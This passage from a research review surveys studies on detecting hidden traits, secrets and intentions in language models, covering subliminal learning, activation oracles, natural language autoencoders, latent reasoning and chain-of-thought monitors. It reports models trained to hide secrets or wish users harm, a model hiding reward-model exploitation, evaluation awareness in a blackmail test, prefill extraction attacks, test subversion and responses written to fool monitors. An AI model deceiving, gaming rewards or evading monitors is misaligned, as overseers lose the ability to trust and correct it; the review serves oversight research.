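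The student that learns most from a teacher is sometimes built on a different checkpoint. Tang and colleagues also paired checkpoints from different points in pretraining, and found that numbers from teachers built on Pythia-160M's checkpoint at step 85,000 had more effect on later checkpoints than on that one. Across such pairings, the product of a teacher score and a student score, corrected for how close the checkpoints were, explained about 95–98% of the variation in transfer. Teaching and learning appear to be separate abilities, so if one student learns nothing from a set of numbers, another still might.

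### Why does it work?

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a common starting point should help. In a simplified case, the student starts with weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + d, where d is a small change from training. Let J be the matrix describing how the model's outputs on some text change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and d is η|Jd|², which can't be negative. So the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and almost always moves it closer, whatever the text is about. If the two models start from different weights, most of the difference in their outputs is unrelated to d, and the argument fails.

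The argument doesn't directly cover a teacher whose trait comes from a system prompt, because its weights are identical to the student's and d is zero. For this case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that training builds an approximation of this vector into the student. In support, vectors from two variants of OLMo 3 each helped predict the numbers the other variant wrote, whereas vectors from a different model family did not.

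In two other accounts, the signal is in particular tokens. Zur and colleagues proposed that making "owl" more likely also makes some unrelated tokens more likely, including certain numbers, because the model's representations of those tokens overlap with its representation of "owl". Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would continue a list differently. When they left those positions out of training, the effect went away.

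The signal may be simpler still in small models. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies, then drew random numbers with those frequencies, keeping nothing else from the teacher's lists. Students trained on the random numbers showed 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but 5–36% in OLMo. In larger chat models, Cloud's and Schrodi's groups both found that shuffling the numbers between replies removed most of the effect.

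In the Pythia cases, a large part of the signal is in how often each number appears, which anyone could count. Given enough labelled lists from owl-loving and train-loving teachers, a classifier that counts numbers should be able to separate them. Without labels, an outsider could see that some numbers were unusually common but could not connect them with owls. The student makes that connection because its weights link the numbers to owls in roughly the same way as the teacher's weights do.

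### Scoring the text instead of asking about it

An observer can also recover the trait without training. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. He put a description of an owl-loving assistant in front of a number list and recorded the probability that the base model gave to the list. He did the same with a description of a train-loving assistant. The score for a list x is

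Λ(x) = log P(x | owl description) − log P(x | train description),

and a positive score points to owls. A single list is weak evidence, with an AUROC of 0.62. Adding up the scores for 30 lists raised it to 0.96. That is about what simple accumulation predicts: if the scores were independent and normally distributed, 0.62 would grow to 0.95.

Amram compared this method with two prompted classifiers, which saw the same responses along with the two candidate system prompts and had to say which assistant had written them. One was the Olmo 3 model that had produced the text and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The AUROCs for 30 responses were:

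| What the observer had to tell apart | Base model's scores | Olmo, asked | GPT-4.1, asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl-lover or train-lover, from numbers | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Owl-lover or no hidden prompt, from numbers | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Owl-lover or eagle-lover, from numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Secret wish to harm the user or no hidden prompt, from advice | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

In the last row, the responses were short answers to everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives you too much change. Amram told the model to wish the user harm but behave helpfully, then filtered out any answers that looked suspicious. He found it very hard to see any secret intention in the remaining answers.

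Olmo was no better than GPT-4.1 at recognising Olmo's writing. Similarly, the models in Song and colleagues' temperature experiments had no advantage with their own sentences. But when Amram gave Olmo the real system prompts and used its probabilities instead of its verdicts, it separated the sources better than any other observer. A standard result in statistics shows that this is the best possible test, apart from the effect of the filtering, but it requires the exact prompts and the exact model.

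The AUROC of 0.02 in the second row of the table shows that the classifier could distinguish the lists but ranked them in almost exactly the wrong order. Reversing its answers would give 0.98, well above the base model's 0.70. Amram didn't do this, because knowing that the answers need reversing takes labelled examples. For an auditor who has a few, the classifier would be the best observer in that row.

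Both kinds of observer were told what to look for, so that can't explain the gap between them. But one is a base model that scores every token, while the other is an assistant that gives an overall verdict. Amram's tests across model families suggest that using a base model rather than an assistant matters. On advice written by Olmo, the Qwen base model reached an AUROC of 0.82. Qwen's assistant version scored the same text with the real system prompts and reached only 0.61.

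Knowing what to look for matters a great deal in practice. With six candidate prompts instead of two, the base model picked the right one from 30 answers 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A vague description was misleading. "The assistant has a hidden intention", padded to resemble the real prompt, separated the secretly harmful assistant from the unprompted one with an AUROC of 0.95. But it also separated the owl-lover, which had no hidden intention, with an AUROC of 1.00, so it was mostly detecting that the assistant had been given some system prompt. This doesn't explain all the results, since specific descriptions separated a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship with an AUROC of 0.88.

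Amram also trained Olmo students on the owl-lover's numbers. They named owls only 0–2% of the time, although the preference was detectable in the base model's scores on the same kind of lists. He used only one training run per student, but the result suggests that a student's failure to pick up a preference doesn't prove that the text contains no trace of it.

### When nobody knows what to look for

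Someone auditing a dataset usually doesn't know in advance which hidden instructions to test for. One option, used in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), is to search for the system prompt under which the parent model gives the dataset the highest probability. Finding the exact optimum is too hard, but an approximate search recovered prompts similar in meaning to the teacher's.

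An observer can also train student models on a teacher's text and see how they change. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) have one suspect teacher write several datasets for different tasks, and train a separate copy of the base model on each. A trait that the teacher puts into everything should change every copy by about the same amount, whereas the effect of a skill such as coding should vary with the task. They therefore divide the average weight change in each direction by the variance between copies in that direction.

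Suppose three copies change by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait direction and by 2, 5 and 8 along a skill direction. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance (0.0067 and 6) gives 150 for the trait and 0.83 for the skill. Egan and colleagues then exaggerate the resulting direction in a model and read the model's output. When they tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with hidden animal preferences, the exaggerated model mentioned the preferred animal in answers to unrelated questions.

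With this method, the auditor doesn't have to guess the trait but needs much more than one text, namely the base model's weights and a teacher that will write on demand. The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person still has to judge the result. If the trait is useful for the tasks, or differs a lot between datasets, the division won't isolate it.

Even a student that learns something may not reveal the teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's output changed the probability of 30 possible answers, such as colours. Training on the output of a teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". The teacher's own trait gained the most in 222 of 900 combinations of teacher and experimental condition, compared with 30 expected by chance. Gains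 were concentrated in related traits in every condition, so an auditor who looks for the biggest change will often find a related trait instead of the teacher's own. These experiments used only students with the teacher's weights, and some students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text.

Some traits may be hidden from all of these observers. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) distinguishes traits tied to a particular word from behaviours spread through the body of the network. An auditor can find the first kind in a trained student's logits, and can sometimes guess its meaning from the data before training. In the paper's experiments, no test of the finished model detected the behaviour of the second kind.

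### Human or AI?

In subliminal learning, the successful observers have either the right weights or a good hypothesis. In Laubrock (2026), they have labelled examples. *Represented but misread* compares how well very different observers can tell whether the same German texts came from a person or an AI. Authorship is a fact about a text's origin, not a model's internal state, so the results don't show how well anyone could read such a state.

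Laubrock used 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. The simplest observer was a classifier that sees only how often words and word pairs occur. He trained it on part of each collection and tested it on the rest, keeping all versions of the same original together so that it couldn't succeed by recognising a topic. He also asked six open-weight chat models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and ran EditLens, an existing detector trained on English. His results convert to these AUROCs:

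| Texts | Word frequencies | EditLens | Six chat models, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.28–0.58 |
| Newspaper segments | at least 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.24–0.52 |
| Textbook summaries | at least 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.36–0.68 |

The classifier's advantage comes largely from its training data. It learned from labelled texts of the same kind it had to judge, whereas the chat models were given only the question. EditLens was trained on many labelled texts of other kinds, and it did little better than guessing on the chat messages. Human readers in a separate experiment reached 0.82 on those messages without training a classifier, though they presumably drew on years of experience with how friends write.

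Several chat models scored well below 0.5, so they were detecting real differences but attributing them to the wrong source. Most took long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but the AI messages in this collection used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. The scores come from the probabilities of the two answers rather than from the answer a user would see, which in most conditions was the same for more than 95% of the texts.

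Laubrock put 16 labelled examples in the prompt, which should help if missing labels are the problem. Performance improved reliably in 8 of 11 conditions on the chat messages and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. The improvements were modest, and two of the chat models still ranked the chat messages backwards.

Labels from the wrong source can also do harm. Laubrock fine-tuned a base model on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. The model got better at judging newspaper segments and textbook summaries, but it then tended to rank human chat messages as more likely to be AI-written than the AI ones. The same feature can indicate AI writing in a newspaper and human writing in a group chat.

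### Does a more capable observer always read more?

Laubrock's pilot study gives some support to the idea. Four commercial models judged the chat messages and rated their confidence. Depending on the wording of the prompt, the AUROC of these ratings was 0.20–0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.53–0.73 for GPT-5.4, 0.63–0.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.69–0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6. The larger model from each developer did better, and Opus's best result matched the word-frequency classifier's without using any labels. GPT-5.4 and Opus may have had an advantage because they wrote the AI messages. Even so, none of the four models labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI.

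A general advantage in capability can easily be smaller than the other advantages. The word-frequency classifier has no understanding of German and beat nearly all of the models. In Amram's study, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo perfectly separated an owl-lover's advice from ordinary advice when asked, while GPT-4.1 stayed at chance. The owl-lover said "I" in 56% of its answers, compared with 4% for the ordinary assistant, so the clue was in plain view. Olmo may have known what it meant because it had written the text. (GPT-4.1 is also an old model by now, and a current one might notice.)

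Training a model to be a more useful assistant can make it a worse observer. Laubrock compared each chat model with its own base model on the same prompt, and average sensitivity to authorship fell in all six model families, though only slightly in two. But assistant training doesn't make models worse at every reading task. In several models, the same kind of training fixed poor answers about whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", are true.

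Some apparent differences in capability between observers may come from how closely each one resembles the model that wrote the text. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 158 texts with hidden messages. The model that had written nearly all of the texts recovered 157 of the messages, and the other two recovered 19 and 1. Policy-as-monitor, in which a copy of the monitored model predicts that model's output, also relies on this kind of resemblance.

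None of these studies isolates the effect of capability. To do that, researchers would have to give a small and a large model the same labelled examples and hypotheses, on text that neither had written, and use the same method to get an answer from each. The method matters because a model can fail when asked for a verdict but succeed when someone reads its probabilities.

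## How much more can an observer recover with access to the model's internals?

To compare what text and activations reveal, researchers need a model that keeps a known fact out of its replies. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to act on a secret but deny having one. They then had smaller language models guess each secret, either from text alone or with extra information from the activations.

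### Three kinds of secret

The first model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, plays the party game Taboo. It gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. The word never appeared in its training data, so the model had to infer it from example hints. A second version of Gemma answers health and lifestyle questions as if the user were a woman (or a man, in another copy), but claims not to know the user's gender. The third model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an extra instruction encoded in Base64 with each prompt, such as an instruction to reply in Polish. It follows the instruction but won't reveal it.

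The guessing model, or *auditor*, is told what type of secret to look for. It gets one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. For the instruction, Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor that can't decode Base64, because otherwise it could have read the secret in the prompt.

A model's ordinary replies can reveal its secret. If the secret is "gold", for example, good hints about it will point to gold. The researchers therefore also used direct prompts, which demand the secret. If the model refuses, its reply contains no clue.

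### Tokens from the middle of the network

Cywiński and colleagues applied the logit lens at a middle layer of the models and gave the auditor the highest-ranked tokens. In one example, which they picked for its clarity, the model denied knowing the user's gender while its activations pointed strongly to a woman.

They also used a *sparse autoencoder*, which approximates a vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. To give less weight to features that are active on almost any text, they multiplied each feature's average activity by log(1/d), where d is the share of text on which it is active. This factor is 0.69 for a feature active on half of all text and 6.9 for one active on a thousandth. The auditor then saw descriptions of the top features, or the tokens closest to them.

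On ordinary prompts, both methods improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same information from the original models, which had no secrets, generally didn't help, so the improvement came from information about the secret rather than from giving the auditor more to read. It did help slightly with the encoded instructions, because Llama could already decode some Base64.

On direct prompts, the best methods used no activations at all. In a *prefill attack*, the researchers write the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message, which begins as a correct guess. The results were as follows:

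| Secret | Prefill methods, text only | Logit lens and sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | Largely ineffective | Largely ineffective |
| User's gender | Over 90% success | Better than the reply alone, but worse than prefill |
| Encoded instruction | Over 90% success | Better than the reply alone, but worse than prefill |

The internal methods probably did worse because a model can refuse a demand without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that point. Prefill methods make the model produce the secret. On Taboo, training had strongly suppressed the English word, and prefill worked notably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

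Prefill methods use only text, but they require more control over the model than many users have. They also create new text. Someone reviewing an existing transcript could instead run it through the model again and read the activations, leaving the transcript unchanged.

The internal methods looked much better on Taboo in an earlier draft of the study. The Taboo and gender models in that draft had not trained on any unrelated chat, which biased their activations towards the secret. In the later version, unrelated examples outnumbered secret ones ten to one. Other experiments with artificial secrets could easily have the same problem. Cywiński and colleagues also expect secrets that arise during normal training to be more spread out and harder to find. But a person might uncover the study's artificial secrets just by talking to the models for a while.

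### Asking a second model about the activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Bersia and Gaintseva apply it to Taboo in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). They run the model under study and record one layer's vector for every token of its reply. They then give the oracle, a fine-tuned copy of the same base model, a question and one placeholder for each recorded vector. They add the vectors to the oracle's residual stream at the placeholders, and the oracle writes an answer. Researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they know, for example because the answer was in the other model's instructions.

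Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, including "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on the original Qwen's activations named the exact word 93% of the time when the copies gave hints. A person might have guessed many of those words from the hints, but the oracle also did well when the same copies wrote uninformative text, so it wasn't relying only on the hints. It did worse on copies trained to refuse attempts to extract the word.

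Training an oracle on activations from the model it was going to read unexpectedly made it worse at finding the secret word. The effect was clearest with copies of the model that gave hints and had trained only on Taboo data. The original oracle found the word in these copies 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word. When a copy had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the oracle trained on a "moon" copy did the reverse.

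The oracles probably learned to ignore the hidden word because it was present throughout their training activations but rarely helped them answer the questions. They hadn't inherited a tendency to conceal the word, since they all started from the original Qwen.

The word still seemed to be available inside the failing oracles. A probe on a late layer could identify it far more often than chance, although the logit lens often ranked it poorly. The probe may partly have been detecting which copy the activations came from, a weakness that Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge in their similar probes on the secret-keeping models. Better evidence is that undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the right word.

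In this experiment, an auditor could avoid the blind spot by using the original oracle. That may not be possible for a production model with an unknown trait in all its activations, because the developer may have no clean version to train an oracle on. However, the evidence for such blind spots comes from one small model and five artificial secrets.

### Describing a vector and rebuilding it

An auditor using an oracle has to know what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that simple rewording of the questions changed the scores of its own oracles by about 10% in either direction. A question can also contain details that the oracle uses to make up an answer.

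Their alternative, a *natural language autoencoder*, needs no question and has two parts. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the model under study, receives a fixed prompt with the vector in place of one token's input and writes a short description of the vector. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the model's earlier layers, receives only the description and produces a vector. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its vector closer to the original, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a closer match.

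The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the average squared error from always guessing the average vector. If those errors are 0.3 and 1, the score is 0.7. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be in readable English, so the two parts could develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each vector, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that starting point. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

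The descriptions still contain many false details. For example, one description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes and claims that recur at several positions are more reliable. But the researchers could only check claims about the text by comparing a description with the passage, and they couldn't check claims about what the model was computing this way.

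### Suspicion that the model doesn't write down

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In the example they give, Opus didn't blackmail the engineer or mention a test in its reasoning. But the verbalizer's description of Opus's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

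To measure this across many tests, they took descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. That result is compatible with a true flagging rate of up to about 14% on ordinary transcripts, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence for any single evaluation.

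The changes in the flag rate are more convincing. The rate rose or fell as expected in all six evaluations where the researchers pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. When they made the prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations they tried, though some of the differences were within noise.

The method can also miss suspicion that the model states in its text. It flagged fewer transcripts from the blackmail test than a grader reading the model's words did. A sample of 50 positions can easily miss one remark in several thousand tokens, and even positions next to such remarks produced descriptions that didn't mention a test.

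Nobody knows what Opus "believed" in these tests, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a model with a planted secret. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of flaws in *reward models*, which score AI answers during training. It had learned to exploit those flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find the root cause of this behavior.

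The auditor could succeed with only conversation and a sparse autoencoder, but sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of individual quirks the auditor found, and searching the pretraining documents worked well without it. The layer also mattered, because autoencoders trained on a later layer yielded descriptions of specific quirks but not of the reward models behind them.

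### Did the verbalizer already know the secret?

The verbalizer in the Haiku experiment started as a copy of the secret-keeping model, so it had learned from the same invented documents. It might have mentioned the Oxford study because of that training, even if the vector contained only a weak cue. An auditor would still benefit, but the experiment is less convincing evidence of what the activations contained.

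Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took existing verbalizers for four open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and applied them without further training to versions of those models trained to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

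Torrielli and colleagues tested whether verbalizers just reconstruct the nearby text and elaborate on it, a common objection to such methods. They compared models with different secrets at positions where the text is identical and contains none of the three words. At those positions, the verbalizers named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time, a difference that the text can't explain.

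Cywiński and colleagues had poor results on Taboo, but the two studies measured different things. Torrielli and colleagues read every position and counted how often the secret word came up, whereas Cywiński's auditor saw selected information and had to commit to one guess. The secrets were also artificial, and an auditor who didn't know there was a hidden word might not see why "moon" kept appearing.

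### Identification and explanation

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does. Suppose a description mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words, in which case deleting the claim about softening bad news would not affect the reconstruction score. Replacing that claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

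Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from descriptions hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that all these claims were about the input text. They also point out that deleting false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the score measures closeness rather than truth.

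One experiment is a harder case for Šekrst and Geld, because editing a description changed what the model did. A user asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of Opus's activations, had the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into vectors, and added the difference to the activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state affects the choice, but they don't think this shows that the state is a belief about rewards. It could instead represent the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs. Similarly, the state that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues associate with being tested might only represent that a prompt looks artificial.

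Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods. For example, their autoencoder suggested that an early version of Opus was replying to English prompts in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. Šekrst and Geld answer that such checks are missing where they matter most, in cases of deception or hidden goals. They propose reporting explanatory claims separately and testing a sample of them by changing the activations.

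Their argument seems right about what the reconstruction score can establish, but identification is enough for some targets, such as a secret word, where an auditor needs only the word itself. The argument matters more for evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it is much more worrying than one that merely recognises the format of an exam.

### Reasoning without readable words

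In *latent reasoning*, a model feeds its final vector back in as the next input several times before writing an answer, instead of writing out its intermediate steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how much this hides from a monitor.

They gave models maths problems and common-sense questions with a hint containing the correct answer, and counted the model as relying on the hint if it would have answered differently without it. All the models were versions of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, which the researchers had further trained to use hints. Some answered directly, some wrote out their reasoning, and some used one of two latent methods, CODI and SIM-CoT. Averaged over training checkpoints, the AUROCs for detecting reliance on the hint were approximately:

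| Task and observer | No reasoning | Written reasoning | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: trained monitor, visible text | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Maths: trained monitor, logit-lens text | n/a | n/a | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Maths: probe on the answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Questions: trained monitor, visible text | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Questions: trained monitor, logit-lens text | n/a | n/a | 0.77 | 0.77 |
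| Questions: probe on the answer | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

In maths, latent reasoning made the visible text less informative, but the logit lens recovered most of the difference, often by turning the latent vectors into numbers from the calculation. On the common-sense questions, it produced mostly unreadable fragments that didn't help the monitor. SIM-CoT comes with a decoder trained to translate each latent step into words, but the translations didn't help the monitor on either task. On the common-sense questions, every translated step followed the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People".

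Written reasoning helped in maths because following the hint often led to an answer that contradicted the reasoning. When the hint had changed the answer, the answer disagreed with the last calculated step 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. In the common-sense questions, the model could usually produce plausible support for whichever option the hint suggested. Ferreira and colleagues created a mismatch by replacing the reasoning in hint-driven cases with reasoning from another question, and the monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

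The probe was the most consistent observer, but it may not have been detecting the hint's influence. By the end of training, the models answered more than 93% of questions correctly when given a hint, so the hint changed the answer in nearly every case where the model would otherwise have been wrong. A probe that recognised hard questions would therefore score well even if it found no trace of the hint. The probes for latent reasoning also transferred poorly to a second set of common-sense questions, where AUROCs fell to 0.74 for CODI and 0.53 for SIM-CoT.

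### Calculations behind a row of dots

A model can also produce text that carries no information about its reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two very large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by putting meaningless filler, such as dots or a counting sequence, between a question and the space for its answer. With filler, DeepSeek's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. When DeepSeek had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%.

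The activations at the dots contain intermediate results that the dots themselves don't show. When the model had to add two numerical facts, the logit lens showed the first number early in the filler, the second later, and their total just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the two numbers still appeared but the total didn't, so an observer could see that the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

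Brauer and colleagues recover such values without labelled examples by applying the logit lens at every layer and filler position. They subtract the average scores across examples, which removes tokens that appear regardless of the question, and combine the remaining scores across positions. The correct intermediate values were among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and task. When a language model judged the top 50 tokens, recovery rose to between 82% and 94%. To check that the judge wasn't simply computing the values itself, the researchers removed the true values from its list. They concluded from this and a similar control that the judge's success depended on the list containing those values.

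Another test showed that the model uses these activations. It replaced the stored activations for 100 dots with those from a question that had the same number to add but a different fact. The other question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

These models are far larger than the ones in the latent-reasoning study, but the tasks make the intermediate values unusually easy to find. Each value is a number or a name that the logit lens can pick out as a token, and anyone who understood the question could work it out. A plan to mislead a user, however, might not correspond to any single token.

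### What a monitor's verdict leaves out

A monitor's activations may also contain evidence of misconduct that is not reflected in its verdict. Researchers have tested this by having open-weight Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 27 billion parameters read transcripts of coding agents and judge whether the agent had cheated. A probe on the monitor's activations as it answered generally separated cheating from honest work better than the probability the monitor assigned to "yes". Descriptions of the activations from a natural language autoencoder recovered part of the probe's advantage.

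How much an observer can recover from a model's activations depends on where the observer reads them. Torrielli and colleagues note that descriptions of activations at evenly spaced positions in a transcript mostly concern the format of the nearby text. Descriptions from the position where the monitor answers a question about cheating worked better on most of the datasets.

This doesn't mean the monitor was deliberately withholding a verdict, because the probe and the classifier that read the descriptions had both learned from labelled transcripts, while the monitor had to answer without examples. Ferrara's probes had the same advantage over the models they tested. A very small language model that read descriptions from evenly spaced positions, without being trained for the task, did little better than chance. The agents and monitors were different models, so the monitor's activations showed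 how it interpreted the transcript, not what the agent had been computing.

The monitor's own chain of thought generally revealed more missed cheating than the autoencoder's descriptions did. Letting a monitor reason before it gives a verdict may therefore recover much of what a bare "no" leaves out, without any access to its activations. The descriptions revealed some cases that the reasoning did not, so a developer could still benefit from using both.

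## How well can monitors read the reasoning of current models?

Guan and colleagues built a suite of tests in which researchers know the hidden fact without relying on the model's reasoning. Several later studies have used parts of the suite. Its three types of test differ in how researchers establish the hidden fact.

In *intervention tests*, the researchers change the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. One such change is adding the professor's hint. Others are closer to ordinary use, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to case notes, letting the user give an opinion about who was in the wrong in a Reddit dispute, or recording the user's gender in a chatbot's memory before asking it for financial advice. If the answers shift, a monitor should find evidence in the reasoning that the added material influenced them.

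*Process tests* use questions with only a few known routes to a solution. In one, the model must calculate how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, has to travel to cover 1,000 metres in an average lifetime of two millionths of a second. Light covers only about 600 metres in that time, so the correct answer (about 86% of the speed of light) requires relativity. Experts listed three sets of theorems that lead to this answer. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should find at least one complete set in the model's reasoning.

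Process tests can measure only true positives. A model that answers incorrectly may still have used the right theorem and made an arithmetic mistake, so there are no clear negative cases, and the researchers set the true negative rate to 1. A monitor that reported every theorem in every text would then get a perfect score, so they also tested their monitors on handwritten negative examples.

In *outcome-property tests*, the result itself shows that the model misbehaved. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes all the checks, the model must have subverted them. In another test, the researchers remove the image from a question about a chart and see whether the model pretends to have read the chart. In a third, they instruct the model to sabotage OpenAI's code while doing a normal task, and the monitor must detect the sabotage without seeing that instruction.

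The suite's score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. Unlike the more common F1 score, which combines the share of misconduct caught with the share of alarms that are correct, this product doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves. If a monitor catches 99% of hacks and clears 99% of honest runs, the product is 0.98 whether hacks make up half the runs or 1% of them, but F1 is 0.99 in the first case and 0.66 in the second. How often hacks occur still matters to anyone acting on the alarms, because half the alarms are false when only 1% of runs are hacks.

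### Which answers are due to the hint?

Suppose a model picks option B in 30% of runs without a hint, and in 60% of runs with a hint that the answer is B. Out of 100 runs with the hint, about 30 of the 60 that end in B would have done so anyway, so the hint is responsible for at least half of them. Nobody can tell which ones, because a B that the model chose because of the hint looks the same as a B it would have chosen regardless.

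The true number may be higher, since the hint may also have determined the answer in some runs that would have ended in B without it. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that, without a hint, guesses among four options and so picks any given one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. The calculation attributes at least 60 of every 85 such answers to the hint (71%), but the hint actually determined 80 of them (94%).

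If p₁ is the rate of hinted answers with the hint and p₀ the rate without it, the minimum share due to the hint is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

A monitor scores 1 for sensitivity if it flags at least this share of the hinted answers, regardless of which ones it flags. In the option B example, flagging 30 of the 60 scores 1 and flagging 15 scores 0.5.

The researchers then multiply by a true negative rate, so that a monitor can't score well by flagging everything. They calculate how often the monitor correctly leaves a run unflagged, both when the model saw the hint but chose another answer and when there was no hint, and take the geometric mean of the two rates. In the runs without the hint, they falsely tell the monitor that the model saw it, so the monitor has to judge from the reasoning. If the monitor that flagged 15 of the 60 leaves 90% of the first group and 99% of the second unflagged, its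 true negative rate is 0.94 and its score is 0.47.

A monitor might simply flag every run that mentions the hint and ends in the hinted answer. To check for this, the researchers wrote examples in which the model mentions the hint but reaches the answer for other reasons, and their monitors rarely flagged these examples. The scoring is still lenient. A monitor could get the maximum sensitivity score by flagging the wrong 30 answers, and the test can't show that any particular chain of thought was misleading.

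### Results by model and channel

Guan and colleagues found that GPT-5 Thinking, used as a monitor, got middling results when it was given only a model's actions, much better results when it was given only the chain of thought, and the best results when it was given everything.

Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help. In a few cases from OpenAI's own training runs, the researchers found that something in the model's final response fooled the monitor. They think the model probably wrote it to get a higher score from the reward model grading it.

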